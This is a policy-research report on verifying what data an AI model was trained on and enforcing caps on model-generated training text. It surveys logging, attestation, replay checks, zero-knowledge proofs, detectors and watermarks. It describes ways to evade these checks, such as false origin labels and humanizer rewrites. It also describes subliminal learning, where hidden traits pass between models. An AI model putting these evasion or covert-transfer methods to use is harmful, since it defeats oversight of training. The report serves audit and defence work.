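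Each link in the chain also has a confidence level. `exact_manifest` means a later stage read the earlier stage's manifest. `path_match` means two separate records name the same folder, for example because fine-tuning loaded a model from where pre-training saved it. Links without enough evidence are labeled `missing`. The team can also register old runs from their saved settings.

These labels would help an inspector tell guessed links from recorded ones, which otherwise look the same. But if someone replaced the files in a folder between two stages, the paths would still match, and the report describes no hashes or signatures that would expose the change. The chain also starts too late for a loop-closure rule, because no stage covers how training data is generated.

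More complete designs exist, mostly as prototypes. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of tools such as audit logs and provenance records. Many of the studies proposed an architecture or built a prototype, but fewer tested their designs under realistic production conditions.

### Why nobody can recreate a lost log

A programmer who loses an ordinary program's build log can often rebuild the program from the same source code and check that its hash matches the original's. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that this fails for a trained model because chips add numbers in an order that varies between runs and round each sum, so the order affects the result. For example, a computer that keeps 16 digits calculates 10¹⁶ + 1 − 10¹⁶ as 0 if it adds first and as 1 if it subtracts first. These differences compound over millions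 of updates, and two runs of the same procedure end with different parameters.

If the company lost B's log, it could retrain with the settings its engineers remember, but neither a different result nor similar test scores would show whether they remembered correctly. The log made during the run is therefore the only authoritative record of it.

Cesarano and Monperrus suggest relying on weaker evidence only for the training itself. Preprocessing and file conversion can give identical results every time, so a checker can repeat those steps and compare hashes. For B, a checker could repeat the deduplication and chunking, but probably not the job in which A rewrote web pages, because a language model's output, like the result of training, varies between runs.

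### Hashes and Merkle trees

A developer can commit to a dataset without publishing it by building a Merkle tree. Software hashes every document, then repeatedly joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair until one hash remains. This final hash, the root, is 32 bytes however large the dataset is, and changing one character in any document changes the root.

B's 10 billion documents would need a tree of 34 levels. If the company gave the root to a regulator before training, it could later prove that a document was on the list by showing the document and 34 other hashes, which take up about 1,100 bytes. The regulator would recompute the path up the tree and compare the result with the root. If the company had sorted the entries by hash, it could also prove that a document was absent by showing the two neighbouring entries it would have fallen between.

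Hashing 40 terabytes of text takes about 11 hours at a gigabyte per second, and a company can divide the work among many processors. The time doesn't depend on the model's size, because hashing doesn't involve the model. But this also means a company could commit to one dataset and train on another, so the regulator has to assume that the run read the listed files and nothing else.

### Signed attestations

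An attestation is a signed statement that a given process used given inputs and produced given outputs. Programmers already write such statements in an open format called in-toto and sign them with Sigstore, a free signing service. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes six claims that a developer should sign for every training run. The last column of the table below applies them to the example of A and B.

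| Claim | Contents | What an inspector would learn about A |
|---|---|---|
| Data lineage | Dataset names, versions, hashes and sampling policy | That A wrote pages, if the dataset's own record names A |
| Code lineage | Scripts, settings and commits | Which commit added A's data loader |
| Software environment | Package versions and system image | Nothing, unless A wrote one of the packages |
| Training settings | Optimiser, learning rate schedule, batch size and random seeds | The learning rate, without A's recommendation |
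| Computing context | Chip type and driver versions | Nothing |
| Run details | Start and end times, and hashes of the logs and the finished model | Which logs belong to B |

The checker verifies the signature and recomputes the hashes of the files it receives. Tan and colleagues propose running this check before anyone trains a model further or deploys it, and using the result to admit, quarantine or block the model. Their position paper reports no measurements, but the process should need little computing, since signing a short statement takes milliseconds. Staff time may be the larger expense. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes an open-source training platform that automatically produces a signed bill of materials for each model, so employees don't have to compile it by hand.

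The reliability of the proof then depends on the signer. Cesarano and Monperrus write that attestation frameworks relocate the gap in verification instead of closing it. In early 2026 attackers compromised the release pipeline of LiteLLM, a widely used AI programming tool, and the legitimate build system issued valid signatures for their malicious version. Under a loop-closure rule, the signer would normally be the company that has to comply.

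### Trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in an isolated area called a trusted execution environment. They can also sign a statement about that program with a key that the manufacturer built in and the machine's owner cannot read. For a training run, the chip would sign hashes of the training program and its data. The checker would compare those hashes with the approved ones and verify the manufacturer's signature, without repeating any training.

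A checker who relies on trusted hardware has to trust the manufacturer and the hardware's isolation. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on checking outsourced training, describes this approach's efficiency as appealing but cites recent attacks on AI workloads in trusted hardware, through the chip's design or the host machine. Cesarano and Monperrus write that hardware-based attestation does not yet exist at the scale of frontier training runs.

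A more ambitious design, called FlexHEG, would put a separate "guarantee processor" next to each AI chip, inside a tamper-proof case. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), it could record hashes of the training data and the amount of computation. If someone opened the case, the device would erase its secret keys and permanently disable itself by blowing fuses. According to the study, developers could soon build on existing commercial hardware, but resisting a determined adversary requires further research.

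Such processors could also help show that a company did no secret runs, by confirming that declared work accounts for all the computation on every chip. This accounting would limit how much text A could have written unnoticed. A model with 100 billion parameters performs about 200 billion operations per token, so rewriting 2 trillion tokens takes about 4 × 10²³ operations. A company would struggle to hide that much work unless it mixed the job with A's ordinary work for customers.

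### Proof of training data

A checker can repeat part of the training instead of relying on the developer's signature or chips. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) developed tests for this purpose in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. The developer gives the checker a transcript of the run, containing the data, the code and settings, and checkpoints (copies of the model routinely saved during training).

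The developer must derive the training run's random seed from hashes of all the documents. The seed determines the model's initial parameters and the order in which it trains on the documents, so changing a single character in the dataset produces a completely different order. A company therefore cannot train on one dataset and then search for an innocent one that would explain the result.

The checker then looks for memorisation. A model predicts text better just after training on it, and the advantage fades as training continues. For a document d and a checkpoint W, the score is

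M(d, W) = average error on held-out text − error on d

If the average error is 3.2 and the error on the document is 3.1, the score is 0.1. The score should peak at the first checkpoint after the model trains on that document. Checking 1% of the documents is enough to show the pattern, and adds about 1.3% to the computation needed for training.

Finally, the checker can start from one checkpoint, repeat the training up to the next and compare the result with the saved checkpoint, allowing for rounding differences. This test is the most reliable but takes the most compute, so the checker uses it on stretches of training that look suspicious and on a random sample of the rest.

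Suppose the company declares a set of human-written books but secretly trains B on A's output instead. The memorisation test would expose the switch, because B would show no sign of having recently trained on the books. If B trained on both the books and A's output, the test would miss A's output, because the checker would not know which extra text to look for. Repeating part of the training would reveal the addition if the checker chose a stretch that included A's output.

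If B's run has 1,000 stretches and the checker repeats 20 at random, the check takes about 2% as much computation as the training. The chance of catching undeclared text is 88% if it is in 100 stretches, but only 10% if it is in five. A company that packs a lot of text into a few stretches risks detection, because the parameters change unusually far between checkpoints. But Choi and colleagues concede that they would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few stretches. This is a serious gap for a loop-closure rule, since DeepSeek's small set of reasoning samples had a large effect.

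Newer systems make it more practical to check a training run by repeating parts of it. Su and colleagues designed one for customers who hire another company to fine-tune a model. The provider first commits to its checkpoints, and a committee then picks random stretches of training to repeat. The committee compares gradients, the adjustments that training makes at each step, because differences between final parameters can hide a deviation. To set the tolerance, the team measured how much gradients from honest training differ between chips. The system rejected at most 1.1% of honest stretches and caught all the attacks the team tried, including one designed to stay within the tolerance. Saving a checkpoint every 2,000 steps instead of every step reduced the evidence the provider had to store and send by a factor of about 2,000.

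In this system, the customer supplies the dataset. A successful check shows that the provider used it, but not where the customer got it. The check also assumes that most committee members are honest, and it does not keep the data private in a dispute.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, September 2026) combines quick "fingerprints" of a model's behaviour during training with occasional demands to repeat part of the run. The method also supports exact queries about whether a run included or excluded particular data. A company could use it to show that none of A's logged answers were in B's training data, though an exact query would presumably miss a reworded answer.

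### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the numbers in it. For a training run, the company commits to its data and initial parameters, then produces a proof that a declared training procedure turned them into the finished model. The checker can verify this without repeating the training or seeing the data, and has to trust only the mathematics and the software that implements it.

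Producing the proof is extremely slow. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares earlier systems. The largest, Kaizen, proved the training of an image network with 10.1 million parameters, taking 882 seconds for each training step. The GPT-2 model that Choi and colleagues tested has about 12 times as many parameters and took 18,000 steps to train. Even at Kaizen's rate for the smaller network, proving that many steps would take 184 days.

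Developers can reduce the computation needed by proving less. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) covers only LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of added parameters. Its simplified arithmetic made the model's predictions slightly worse. The paper is a preprint, and its figures need independent confirmation. The proof also enforces quotas on data from each source. In principle, a company could use such a quota to prove that it had kept to a 25% cap on model output without showing anyone its data.

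In Liang and colleagues' method, the company commits to a finished model, an auditor then chooses test questions, and the company proves how the model scored on them. The proof covers only this evaluation, however long the training took, so the method works for much larger models than proofs of training do. But the proof doesn't show how the company made the model, and the team warns against reading it as a guarantee of provenance.

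| System | What the checker can confirm | Largest model tested | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Declared data and their order | 1 billion parameters | 1.3% of training, plus any repeated stretches |
| Su and colleagues | Declared data and procedure | Several types, including a Qwen3 language model | 14.3% of training |
| Liu and Sharma | Data use, training and evaluation | 2 billion parameters | "Minimal" for the developer |
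| Kaizen | Every training step | 10.1 million parameters | 882 seconds per step |
| Akgül and colleagues | LoRA fine-tuning and data quotas | Small added parameter sets | 17 to 31 seconds per step |
| Liang and colleagues | A finished model's test score | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds, plus about half an hour to commit to the model |

The last row is an estimate, because Liang and colleagues timed the main operations separately and added up the times. Frontier models can have a trillion parameters or more, hundreds of times as many as the largest model of reported size in the replay tests.

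### A false origin label

Suppose a vendor has A write a page and sells it to the company as the work of a person. The company's software creates this record:

```
Document:  page-7315
Hash:      9c4e...b27a
Origin:    human
Source:    licensed archive
Used in:   B, stretch 412
```

A log can falsely label a model-written page "human" and still pass every one of these checks. The hash matches the page, and the signature shows that nobody has altered the record since the company made it. Trusted hardware confirms that the training program loaded the page, and a checker who repeats that stretch of training gets the expected result. A zero-knowledge proof shows that pages labeled "model" stay below the cap. The hash identifies the page's bytes, and the stronger methods prove that the run used them. None of this establishes who wrote the page, so whoever first enters the label can make every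 later proof misleading.

The company could reduce this risk by recording text when a model writes it. A's server would hash each answer and add it to a signed log, and a program would later compare the log with B's dataset. This would catch page-7315 if the vendor had used the company's own server and left the text unchanged. Edited text would not match its hash, but an inspector could still compare totals. If the logs show that A wrote 2 trillion tokens for training and only 1.5 trillion in the dataset are labeled as A's, the company has to explain the difference. Text from another company's model would not appear in these logs, so detecting it would require statistical tests of the text or of the finished model.

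### Logging reinforcement learning

Choi and colleagues' tests do not apply to reinforcement learning, because they derive the seed from the whole dataset before training starts. During DeepSeek-R1's development, a checker could have applied them to the fine-tuning that produced Dev3, but not to the training of R1-Zero, which generated its own examples as it trained.

For such a run, the company has to log each attempt as it happens. A useful entry would contain the question, the answer, the version of the parameters that produced the answer, the score, and the program or model that gave it. If the model used a search engine or another outside tool, the entry should include what the tool returned, since the same search may give different results a week later. Each entry can also include the hash of the one before it. If the company sends the latest hash to an outsider every day, it cannot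 later insert or remove an entry without detection.

Even a full log would be small. If R1-Zero's roughly 5.3 million attempts averaged 10,000 tokens each, they would take up about 212 gigabytes, which would cost roughly $5 a month to store in the cloud.

To confirm an entry, a checker could load the recorded version of the parameters and calculate how probable each word of the saved answer was. If another model wrote the answer, more of its words would probably have a low probability under these parameters. Asking the model the same question again wouldn't confirm the entry, because one different word early in the answer can change everything after it. The checker could also rerun any fixed scoring rules and repeat the parameter update from the saved answers and scores. Each of these steps exists in some form, but the idea that they could be combined to check lineage is an inference from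 the methods above.

### Who would check the logs

Internal auditors can see a company's data, code and logs already, so they pose the smallest risk to its secrets. But they work for the company, and a finding that B broke a loop-closure rule could delay a release the company depends on. Outside auditors are more independent, but they usually see only what the company chooses to show them. Choi and colleagues assume a checker with access to the training data, the code and the model, far more than a company normally gives outsiders.

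In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. An embedded evaluator would help check lineage mainly by being present during a run, when they could collect hashes as the company creates them, before anybody knows which parts will matter. After the company has committed to its checkpoints, the evaluator could choose which stretches of training to repeat. If the evaluator chose first, the company could prepare only the stretches it expected the evaluator to examine. The promise would help with lineage only if it covered access to the raw logs and the right to have training repeated.

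Few evaluators own enough chips to repeat any part of a frontier run. Choi and colleagues suggest that the company could repeat a chosen stretch on its own cluster and save checkpoints more often. For a 1,000-step stretch, the company might save a checkpoint every 100 steps, and the evaluator would pick one of the ten intervals. After two more rounds, the evaluator would have only a single step to repeat. Even one step needs enough chips to hold the model, so an evaluator might have to use the company's cluster and trust that it runs the right program, which trusted hardware could help confirm.

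### Secrecy, cost and under-declaration

A full transcript would show competitors a company's data mixture and training settings, which companies keep secret. The company can instead hand over only hashes and keep the data on an isolated cluster that both sides trust, where the checker examines the few documents and training segments it has chosen. Even a list of hashes can reveal some of what the data contains, because anyone who owns a book could hash it and look for a match. Sharing only the root of the Merkle tree built from those hashes avoids this. Zero-knowledge proofs would protect secrets best, but they cannot yet cover the training of a large model.

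If the overhead percentages in the table held for a $100 million training run, the tests by Choi and colleagues would add $1.3 million, before any repeated training, and the system by Su and colleagues would add $14.3 million. Each checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model might also need 12 terabytes of storage, so keeping 1,000 of them would cost about $276,000 a month at ordinary cloud prices. A company could keep fewer, but the checker would then have to repeat longer stretches of training.

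A company that wants to stay under a cap has an incentive to declare less model output than it used. Su and colleagues address a similar incentive by requiring a deposit, which the provider loses if the committee catches a deviation. They calculate how large the deposit must be to make honesty more profitable than cheating, and a fine could be set the same way. Suppose an undeclared use of A is worth $50 million to the company, and the company loses that gain if caught. With a 10% chance of detection, the fine must exceed $450 million to make cheating unprofitable on average. With an 88% chance, a fine of about $7 million is enough. More frequent checks can therefore replace very large fines, which a court might refuse to impose.

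This calculation works only for lies that a checker has some chance of detecting. Repeating the training will never expose a false origin label, so the company's risk in falsifying one comes from employees, vendors and tests of the text itself. The law could instead reduce what the company gains from poor records by counting every document without evidence of its origin as model output. A missing record would then push the company towards the cap, giving it a reason to collect evidence for each human-written page. The company would still have a reason to forge that evidence, but forging records for millions of pages takes more work and more people than leaving a field blank.

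## Detecting model output that no record declares

If a vendor sells A's pages as human writing, the company's records will contain the same error. An inspector can still look for signs of machine writing in the training data, or for traces of A in the finished model. Some of these tests give only a yes-or-no result, while others estimate the share of machine-written text or identify the source model.

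### AI-text detectors

AI-text detectors work without a watermark or key. Some are classifiers, which are models trained on texts labelled as human or AI-written. Others measure how predictable a text is, because AI-written text tends to use more predictable words than human writing. Binoculars, which is of the second type, divides a text's perplexity (how unpredictable it is to a language model) by a similar figure for how unpredictable two models' predictions are to each other. This partly corrects for unusual subjects, which can make even AI-written text hard to predict.

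Both types produce a score, and the user picks the threshold above which a text counts as AI-written. The detection rate is the share of AI-written texts that score above the threshold, and the false-positive rate is the share of human-written texts that do.

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested five detectors and used two, Binoculars and an open classifier from the company Pangram. They set the thresholds so that each would flag 1% of human-written benchmark text. On a large English benchmark made mostly with 2023-era models, the classifier detected 72.0% of the AI text and Binoculars 72.7%. On text in other languages, the classifier detected 36.3% and Binoculars 15.1%.

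The classifier also had a much higher false positive rate on real web pages than on benchmarks. It flagged 4.5% of English pages captured before 2022, when the web contained almost no AI text, and 28.5% of pre-2022 pages that mixed English with another language. These errors clustered on particular websites, so page templates may have triggered them. Pangram's commercial detector flagged only 2 of 20,100 pre-2022 pages.

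Mixed authorship is harder to measure. Of the texts that people had written with a model, the open classifier flagged 94.2% and Binoculars flagged 34.1%. The model had written 77% of the tokens in the median text, but a flag doesn't show how much of a text the model wrote, which is necessary for a share test. Some commercial detectors have a "mixed" category. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) counted "mixed" verdicts as human, to avoid accusing reviewers who had only polished their own writing with a model. An enforcer would also have to choose how to count mixed texts, and that choice could determine whether a dataset exceeds a cap.

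Paraphrasing reduces the detection rate, though how much depends on the tool. In *Evaluating the Performance of AI Text Detectors, Few-Shot and Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025), three of the better detectors caught 81% to 84% of DeepSeek's text after an ordinary paraphrase and 52% to 71% after one meant to sound human. Some companies sell "humanizers", programs that rewrite AI text to evade detection. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero, another commercial detector, missed over 96% of AI rewrites after one such program had altered them.

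In the same paper, the two detectors flagged 14.9% and 8.9% of original academic abstracts from 2023 to 2025, compared with advertised false-positive rates below 1%. But some of those abstracts probably did contain AI text, which weakens the comparison.

Newer models may also be harder to detect. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) compared human-written US government texts with rewrites by current models. Only one of five detectors had an AUROC above 0.8 (guessing would score 0.5), meaning that if given a random AI text and a random human text, it would score the AI text higher more than 80% of the time.

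Suppose A and other models wrote 200 of 1,000 documents, and a detector has a 72% detection rate and a 4.5% false-positive rate. It would correctly flag 144 documents and wrongly flag 36, so a fifth of its flags would be false. It also wouldn't show which model wrote each of the 144. A flag is therefore a reason to inspect a dataset or question its vendor, but it is too weak to support a penalty.

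### AI text on the web

Visokay and colleagues applied their two detectors to 5.1 million web pages sampled from 71 snapshots of Common Crawl, taken between January 2019 and August 2026. After correcting for detector errors, they estimated that about 24% of pages in the latest snapshot contained text that a model had written or edited. The share had been rising by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

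The share of pages containing AI text varies by language and domain. It was 32.8% for pages only in English and 17.0% for pages with no English. It was about 29.5% for .com pages, compared with 6.1% for .edu pages and 5.8% for .gov pages. A developer that prefers university and government sites would therefore collect less AI text, even without a detector.

Visokay and colleagues also describe several narrower estimates. Russell and colleagues examined 186,000 articles that 1,500 American newspapers published in summer 2025 and found signs of AI use in about 9%, mostly at small local outlets. The Pew Research Center studied English pages from Common Crawl in 2026 and reported the share that one detector flagged, without correcting for the detector's errors. Graphite, which studies newly published English articles, found that the AI share rose sharply and then stayed about level from early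 2025 to early 2026. The share for the whole web could still be rising, because each year's new pages add to an older stock that people mostly wrote.

The worked example for B assumes that a fifth of the crawled text was undeclared model output. The 24% estimate gives this assumption some support, but it counts pages, including those a model only edited, while the example counts tokens. B's share would also be lower if the company had used many older snapshots.

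### Correcting the flagged share

To estimate the share of model-written documents in a dataset, an inspector can run a detector on a sample and correct the result, as in the earlier example with code. Let q be the share of documents that the detector flags, s its detection rate, f its false-positive rate and p the true share of model-written documents. The flagged documents consist of correct detections and false alarms:

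q = ps + (1 − p)f

Solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

Suppose the detector flags 15% of B's crawled documents and its false positive rate f is 1%. If it catches 80% of model output (s = 80%), the estimated share of model output in the crawl is p = 0.14/0.79, or 18%. If s is only 40%, perhaps because someone paraphrased the text, then p = 0.14/0.39, or 36%. With a 25% cap on model output in the crawl, B would comply in the first case and violate the cap in the second. The estimate exceeds the cap when s is below 57%, so the company would argue that s is higher than that and the inspector that it is lower.

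A random sample of 100,000 documents is enough to measure q to within about a quarter of a percentage point. Nearly all of the remaining uncertainty comes from s and f, so testing more documents would not settle the argument.

The inspector can measure f on pages captured before 2022, as Visokay and colleagues did. Using a benchmark figure instead can be badly misleading. If the crawl consisted of bilingual pages like those with the 28.5% false-positive rate, and the detector flagged 15% of them, that would be fewer than expected from human writing alone, and the formula would give a negative share.

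Measuring s is harder, because AI text on the web carries no label. On the benchmarks Visokay and colleagues used, the open classifier detected 66% to 100% of the AI text in English. An inspector with access to A could have A rewrite a few thousand pages using the company's own prompts, then count how many the detector flags. That would give a good estimate of s for A's text, but not for text from other models.

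The corrected figure is a share and does not identify any source. It could justify an inspection if it is near or above a cap. It might support a penalty if the share exceeded the cap even at the highest plausible detection rate and the law covered output from all models.

### "Radioactive" watermarks

If the company has deleted or replaced its training data, the inspector can test only the finished model. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) showed in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* that a model trained on watermarked text picks up a slight preference for the watermark's green words. They call such text radioactive because it contaminates the model.

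Researchers used the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-chat to write 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, about 14 million tokens. They then fine-tuned an older Llama model of the same size on datasets in which the watermarked share ranged from 0% to 100%.

The test gave the student watermarked text from the teacher and recorded which word the student predicted at each position. A quarter of the vocabulary was green at each position, so a model that had never trained on the watermarked text should predict a green word about 25% of the time. Like an ordinary watermark detector, this test requires the watermark's key.

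A very small bias toward green words is enough to detect training on watermarked text. A model that had never trained on the watermark would be expected to predict 56,250 green words in 225,000 predictions, or 25%. The probability that it would exceed this by at least 880 or so, reaching about 25.4%, is one in 100,000 (the p-value).

The test works only if it skips repeated phrases. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) explains that a model may predict a green word just because it has read the same phrase a few lines earlier. When Sander and colleagues left repeats in, one version of the test gave overwhelming evidence of a watermark in models that had never trained on watermarked text. The false alarms disappeared after they removed the repeats.

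| What the tester has | Watermarked share of fine-tuning data | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| The watermarked training text and the model itself | 1% | Below 10⁻³⁰ |
| The watermarked training text, but only the model's replies | 1% | Below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Other watermarked text from the teacher, and the model itself | 5% | Below 10⁻⁵ |
| Other watermarked text from the teacher, and only the model's replies | 10% | Below 10⁻⁵ |

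The 13-billion-parameter student gave almost the same result as the 7-billion-parameter one, but the evidence was much stronger after three passes through the data than after one.

It is uncertain how well this would work for B's pre-training, in which the model sees trillions of tokens, most of them once. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) lists the watermarked share of all training tokens among the factors that determine the test's power. A few billion watermarked tokens might therefore be easier to detect in fine-tuning than spread through pre-training.

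Later training weakens the trace. Sander and colleagues fine-tuned a student model a second time on human text, and the p-value rose from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸. *Leave No TRACE* (2025) describes a related test whose p-value rose from about 10⁻⁹⁴ to 10⁻³⁶ after further training on 2.94 million samples. Both results remained highly significant. But in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023), models that had learned to write watermarked text lost the ability after fine-tuning on normal text. An inspector should therefore test the model's predictions on watermarked text, since the text it ordinarily generates may contain no detectable watermark.

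A radioactivity test gives a yes or no for a particular watermark key, so a positive result identifies the company whose model wrote the text. The test doesn't measure how much of the text B trained on or show how the text reached B. B's developer may have crawled web pages that contained watermarked answers from A, or B may have trained on the output of another model that had learned A's watermark. A positive result would therefore justify no more than an inspection under a rule that covers only deliberate use.

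A positive result could support a penalty if the company had used a separate key for A's internal jobs, because text with that mark should never have been on the web. The company couldn't easily object that such marks would spoil the training data, since *Watermark Basins* (2026) found that student models trained by a watermarked teacher kept the usual gains in mathematics from distillation. A negative result means little, because the company may have switched the watermark off.

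### Shared parameters

Other tests look for signs that one model began as a copy of another. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compares two models' parameters. Reordering a model's hidden units (small internal components), along with their connections, does not change its answers. Two models that started from different random parameters would therefore have similar units in the same positions only by chance, but a fine-tuned copy usually keeps its parent's order.

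The test matches each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then checks whether the matched units are in the same positions. It identified all 69 related pairs among 210 pairs drawn from 21 models. It still worked on a model that had trained on 750 billion more tokens than its parent.

A company could defeat this test by shuffling the units. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test that realigns them first, and it worked even after they retrained whole layers from scratch. It doesn't guarantee an exact false-positive rate, but it behaved as it should on 141 unrelated pairs of models.

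These tests cannot detect distillation. Zhu and colleagues count two models as independent if they had different starting parameters, even if one trained on the other's output. If B started from random parameters, the test would classify the two as independent even though A had generated 2 trillion of B's training tokens. It would also find no link between DeepSeek's models and the six smaller ones trained on their output. R1 and R1-Zero would appear related because both were built from V3-Base, but the result would be the same if R1 had never been trained on R1-Zero's output.

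*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that doesn't need the suspect's parameters. Like Choi and colleagues' memorisation test, it relies on the fact that a model's memorisation of training text fades as training continues. If the suspect gives higher probabilities to documents that came later in A's training, it probably descends from A. The tester needs the suspect's probabilities for A's training documents and the order in which A was trained on them, which must have been random. A model unrelated to A should show no such pattern, so the tester can calculate the exact risk of a false accusation.

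In tests on over 40 fine-tuned versions of open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, the p-value was around 10⁻⁸ or lower in all but six cases.

A second version of the method tests a piece of text. The tester repeats the last part of A's training several times with the documents in a new order, then checks whether the real A gives the text an unusually high probability compared with these copies. A few hundred tokens can be enough, so an inspector could test individual documents in B's training data. The result would identify A as the source, which an ordinary detector cannot do. But repeating even 1% of A's training ten times would take a tenth of the computing used to train A.

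Some tests use only what the two models write or predict, and rest on weaker assumptions. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) treats unusual similarity between two models' answers as a sign that one descends from the other, but warns that heavily modified descendants can look unrelated and independent models can look alike. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that independent models trained on similar data can resemble each other more than a real parent and child do. *Stemma* (2026) needs the source model's word probabilities but only text replies from the suspected descendant. It assumes that the descendant's provider won't try to evade the test, which is optimistic if a penalty depends on the result.

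### Finding the teacher

Distillation doesn't copy the teacher's parameters, so a test for it has to look for habits the student learned. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) tried to identify a student's teacher from a list of candidates, using only what the models wrote. Shared word sequences were unreliable clues, but grammatical patterns, such as a preferred order of nouns, verbs and adjectives, worked better.

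A model's teacher is easier to identify from the teacher's full reasoning than from its answers alone. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) picked the right teacher from ten candidates for all seven real models it examined. All seven had the same teacher, DeepSeek-R1, so the result may not carry over to others. When the tester had only R1's final answers, accuracy fell to zero. Most commercial reasoning models hide their full reasoning, so an outsider would be unable to test for them this way. An inspector inside the company could get the reasoning from A's own logs.

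In *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, Chen and Du (2026) trained some small comparison models on a teacher's reasoning and others only on reference answers. They measured how well each model predicted the teacher's reasoning, and compared the suspect model's score with those of both groups. The test identified every distilled model at a threshold that would wrongly flag about 2% of independent ones. The study used one teacher and one kind of student, and a frontier developer would find it expensive to train enough comparison models of B's size.

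| Test | Access needed | Errors | Answer | Possible use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Both models' parameters | Found all 69 related pairs | Yes or no, for a named model | Penalty for reusing parameters |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues, on a model | Order of A's training data, and the suspect's probabilities | p-value of about 10⁻⁸ or lower in all but six of over 40 cases | Yes or no, for a named model | Penalty for reusing parameters |
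| Kuditipudi and colleagues, on text | Order of A's training data, and retrained copies of A | Reliable from a few hundred tokens, with approximate p-values | Yes or no, for a named model | Inspection |
| Wadhwa and colleagues | Writing from the student and a list of candidates | Word sequences alone unreliable | Name of the teacher | Inspection |
| *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* | Reasoning from ten candidates | Right for seven of seven, and for none without the reasoning | Name of the teacher | Inspection |
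| Chen and Du | The teacher's reasoning, and comparison models | Caught every distilled model, with 2% false accusations | Yes or no, for a named teacher | Inspection |

A method that picks the teacher from a list can also name the wrong model if the real teacher is not on the list. This is a serious risk for B, whose data may contain text from many models. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) tries to measure how much each of several teachers contributed, but reports only partial success. None of these tests gives a share that an enforcer could compare with a 25% cap.

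### Subliminal learning

A student model can also pick up a trait from text that shows no sign of it. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They gave a teacher model an instruction such as "You love owls" and had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They kept only the replies that consisted entirely of numbers in the right format, then fine-tuned a student on them, starting from the same base model as the teacher but without the instruction. When they prompted the student for its favourite animal, it often output "owl".

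*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original experiments worked reliably on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but for only four animals on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model. Later researchers have transferred between models a preference for trees and, less consistently, for bands. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports the same effect for preferences about faces in models that process images. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports it in eight other fine-tuning tasks, though unevenly. In the summarising task, a preference for whales transferred almost every time, but one for giraffes never did.

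Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it vanished when they fine-tuned all of the student's parameters, and concluded that it is a by-product of LoRA. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) disputes this. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, the student named the cat 87% of the time with the smallest LoRA adapter and 3% of the time with full fine-tuning. But full fine-tuning also passed on the preference when the student was trained on far more data. If the paper is right, changing every parameter in a large training run does not by itself prevent the effect.

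The effect is fragile in other ways. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the prompt began with the same standard text as in training, but in only 12.9% without it, compared with 8.9% before training. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), the original method worked in only one of four models. It also failed to pass on a more complex statement, "AI is superior to humans".

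Cloud and colleagues found that a teacher model passed traits to a student only if the two shared a base model. Their mathematical explanation is that if two models start from the same parameters, training one on the other's output moves it towards the other, whatever the output is about. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise reports that number sequences did not pass a preference between a Qwen model and an OLMo model in either direction.

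Subliminal learning does not strictly require teacher and student to share a base model, but it is usually weak when they don't. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did many training runs with different settings and counted those in which the student showed a stronger preference than every untreated student. When teacher and student came from the same small Pythia model, 97% of runs met this test, and the preference typically rose by 35.3 percentage points in those runs. When the two had different architectures, 14% met it, with a typical rise of 2.5 points.

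The numbers carry a signal that nobody can see by reading them. Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher model's number sequences with random ones in which each number appeared as often as in the originals. The random sequences produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in Pythia models but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models, so part of the signal must depend on something other than how often each number appears.

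The main lesson for a loop-closure rule is that a developer can't remove A's influence by deleting documents that look suspicious. The numbers had already passed a strict filter, and their content gave no reason for concern. With a record of which model wrote them, the developer would have known of the risk. This lesson applies most strongly inside a single company, where teacher and student often share a base model, as DeepSeek's R1-Zero and Dev1 did.

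These experiments don't show that every synthetic dataset passes on hidden traits, or that a model can transmit complicated goals this way. They also don't give an inspector a test. If A and B both preferred owls, the preference could have come from ordinary web pages that both were trained on. Such a match can't show how much of one model's training data came from the other, or reliably show whether any did. At most, it might prompt an inspection.

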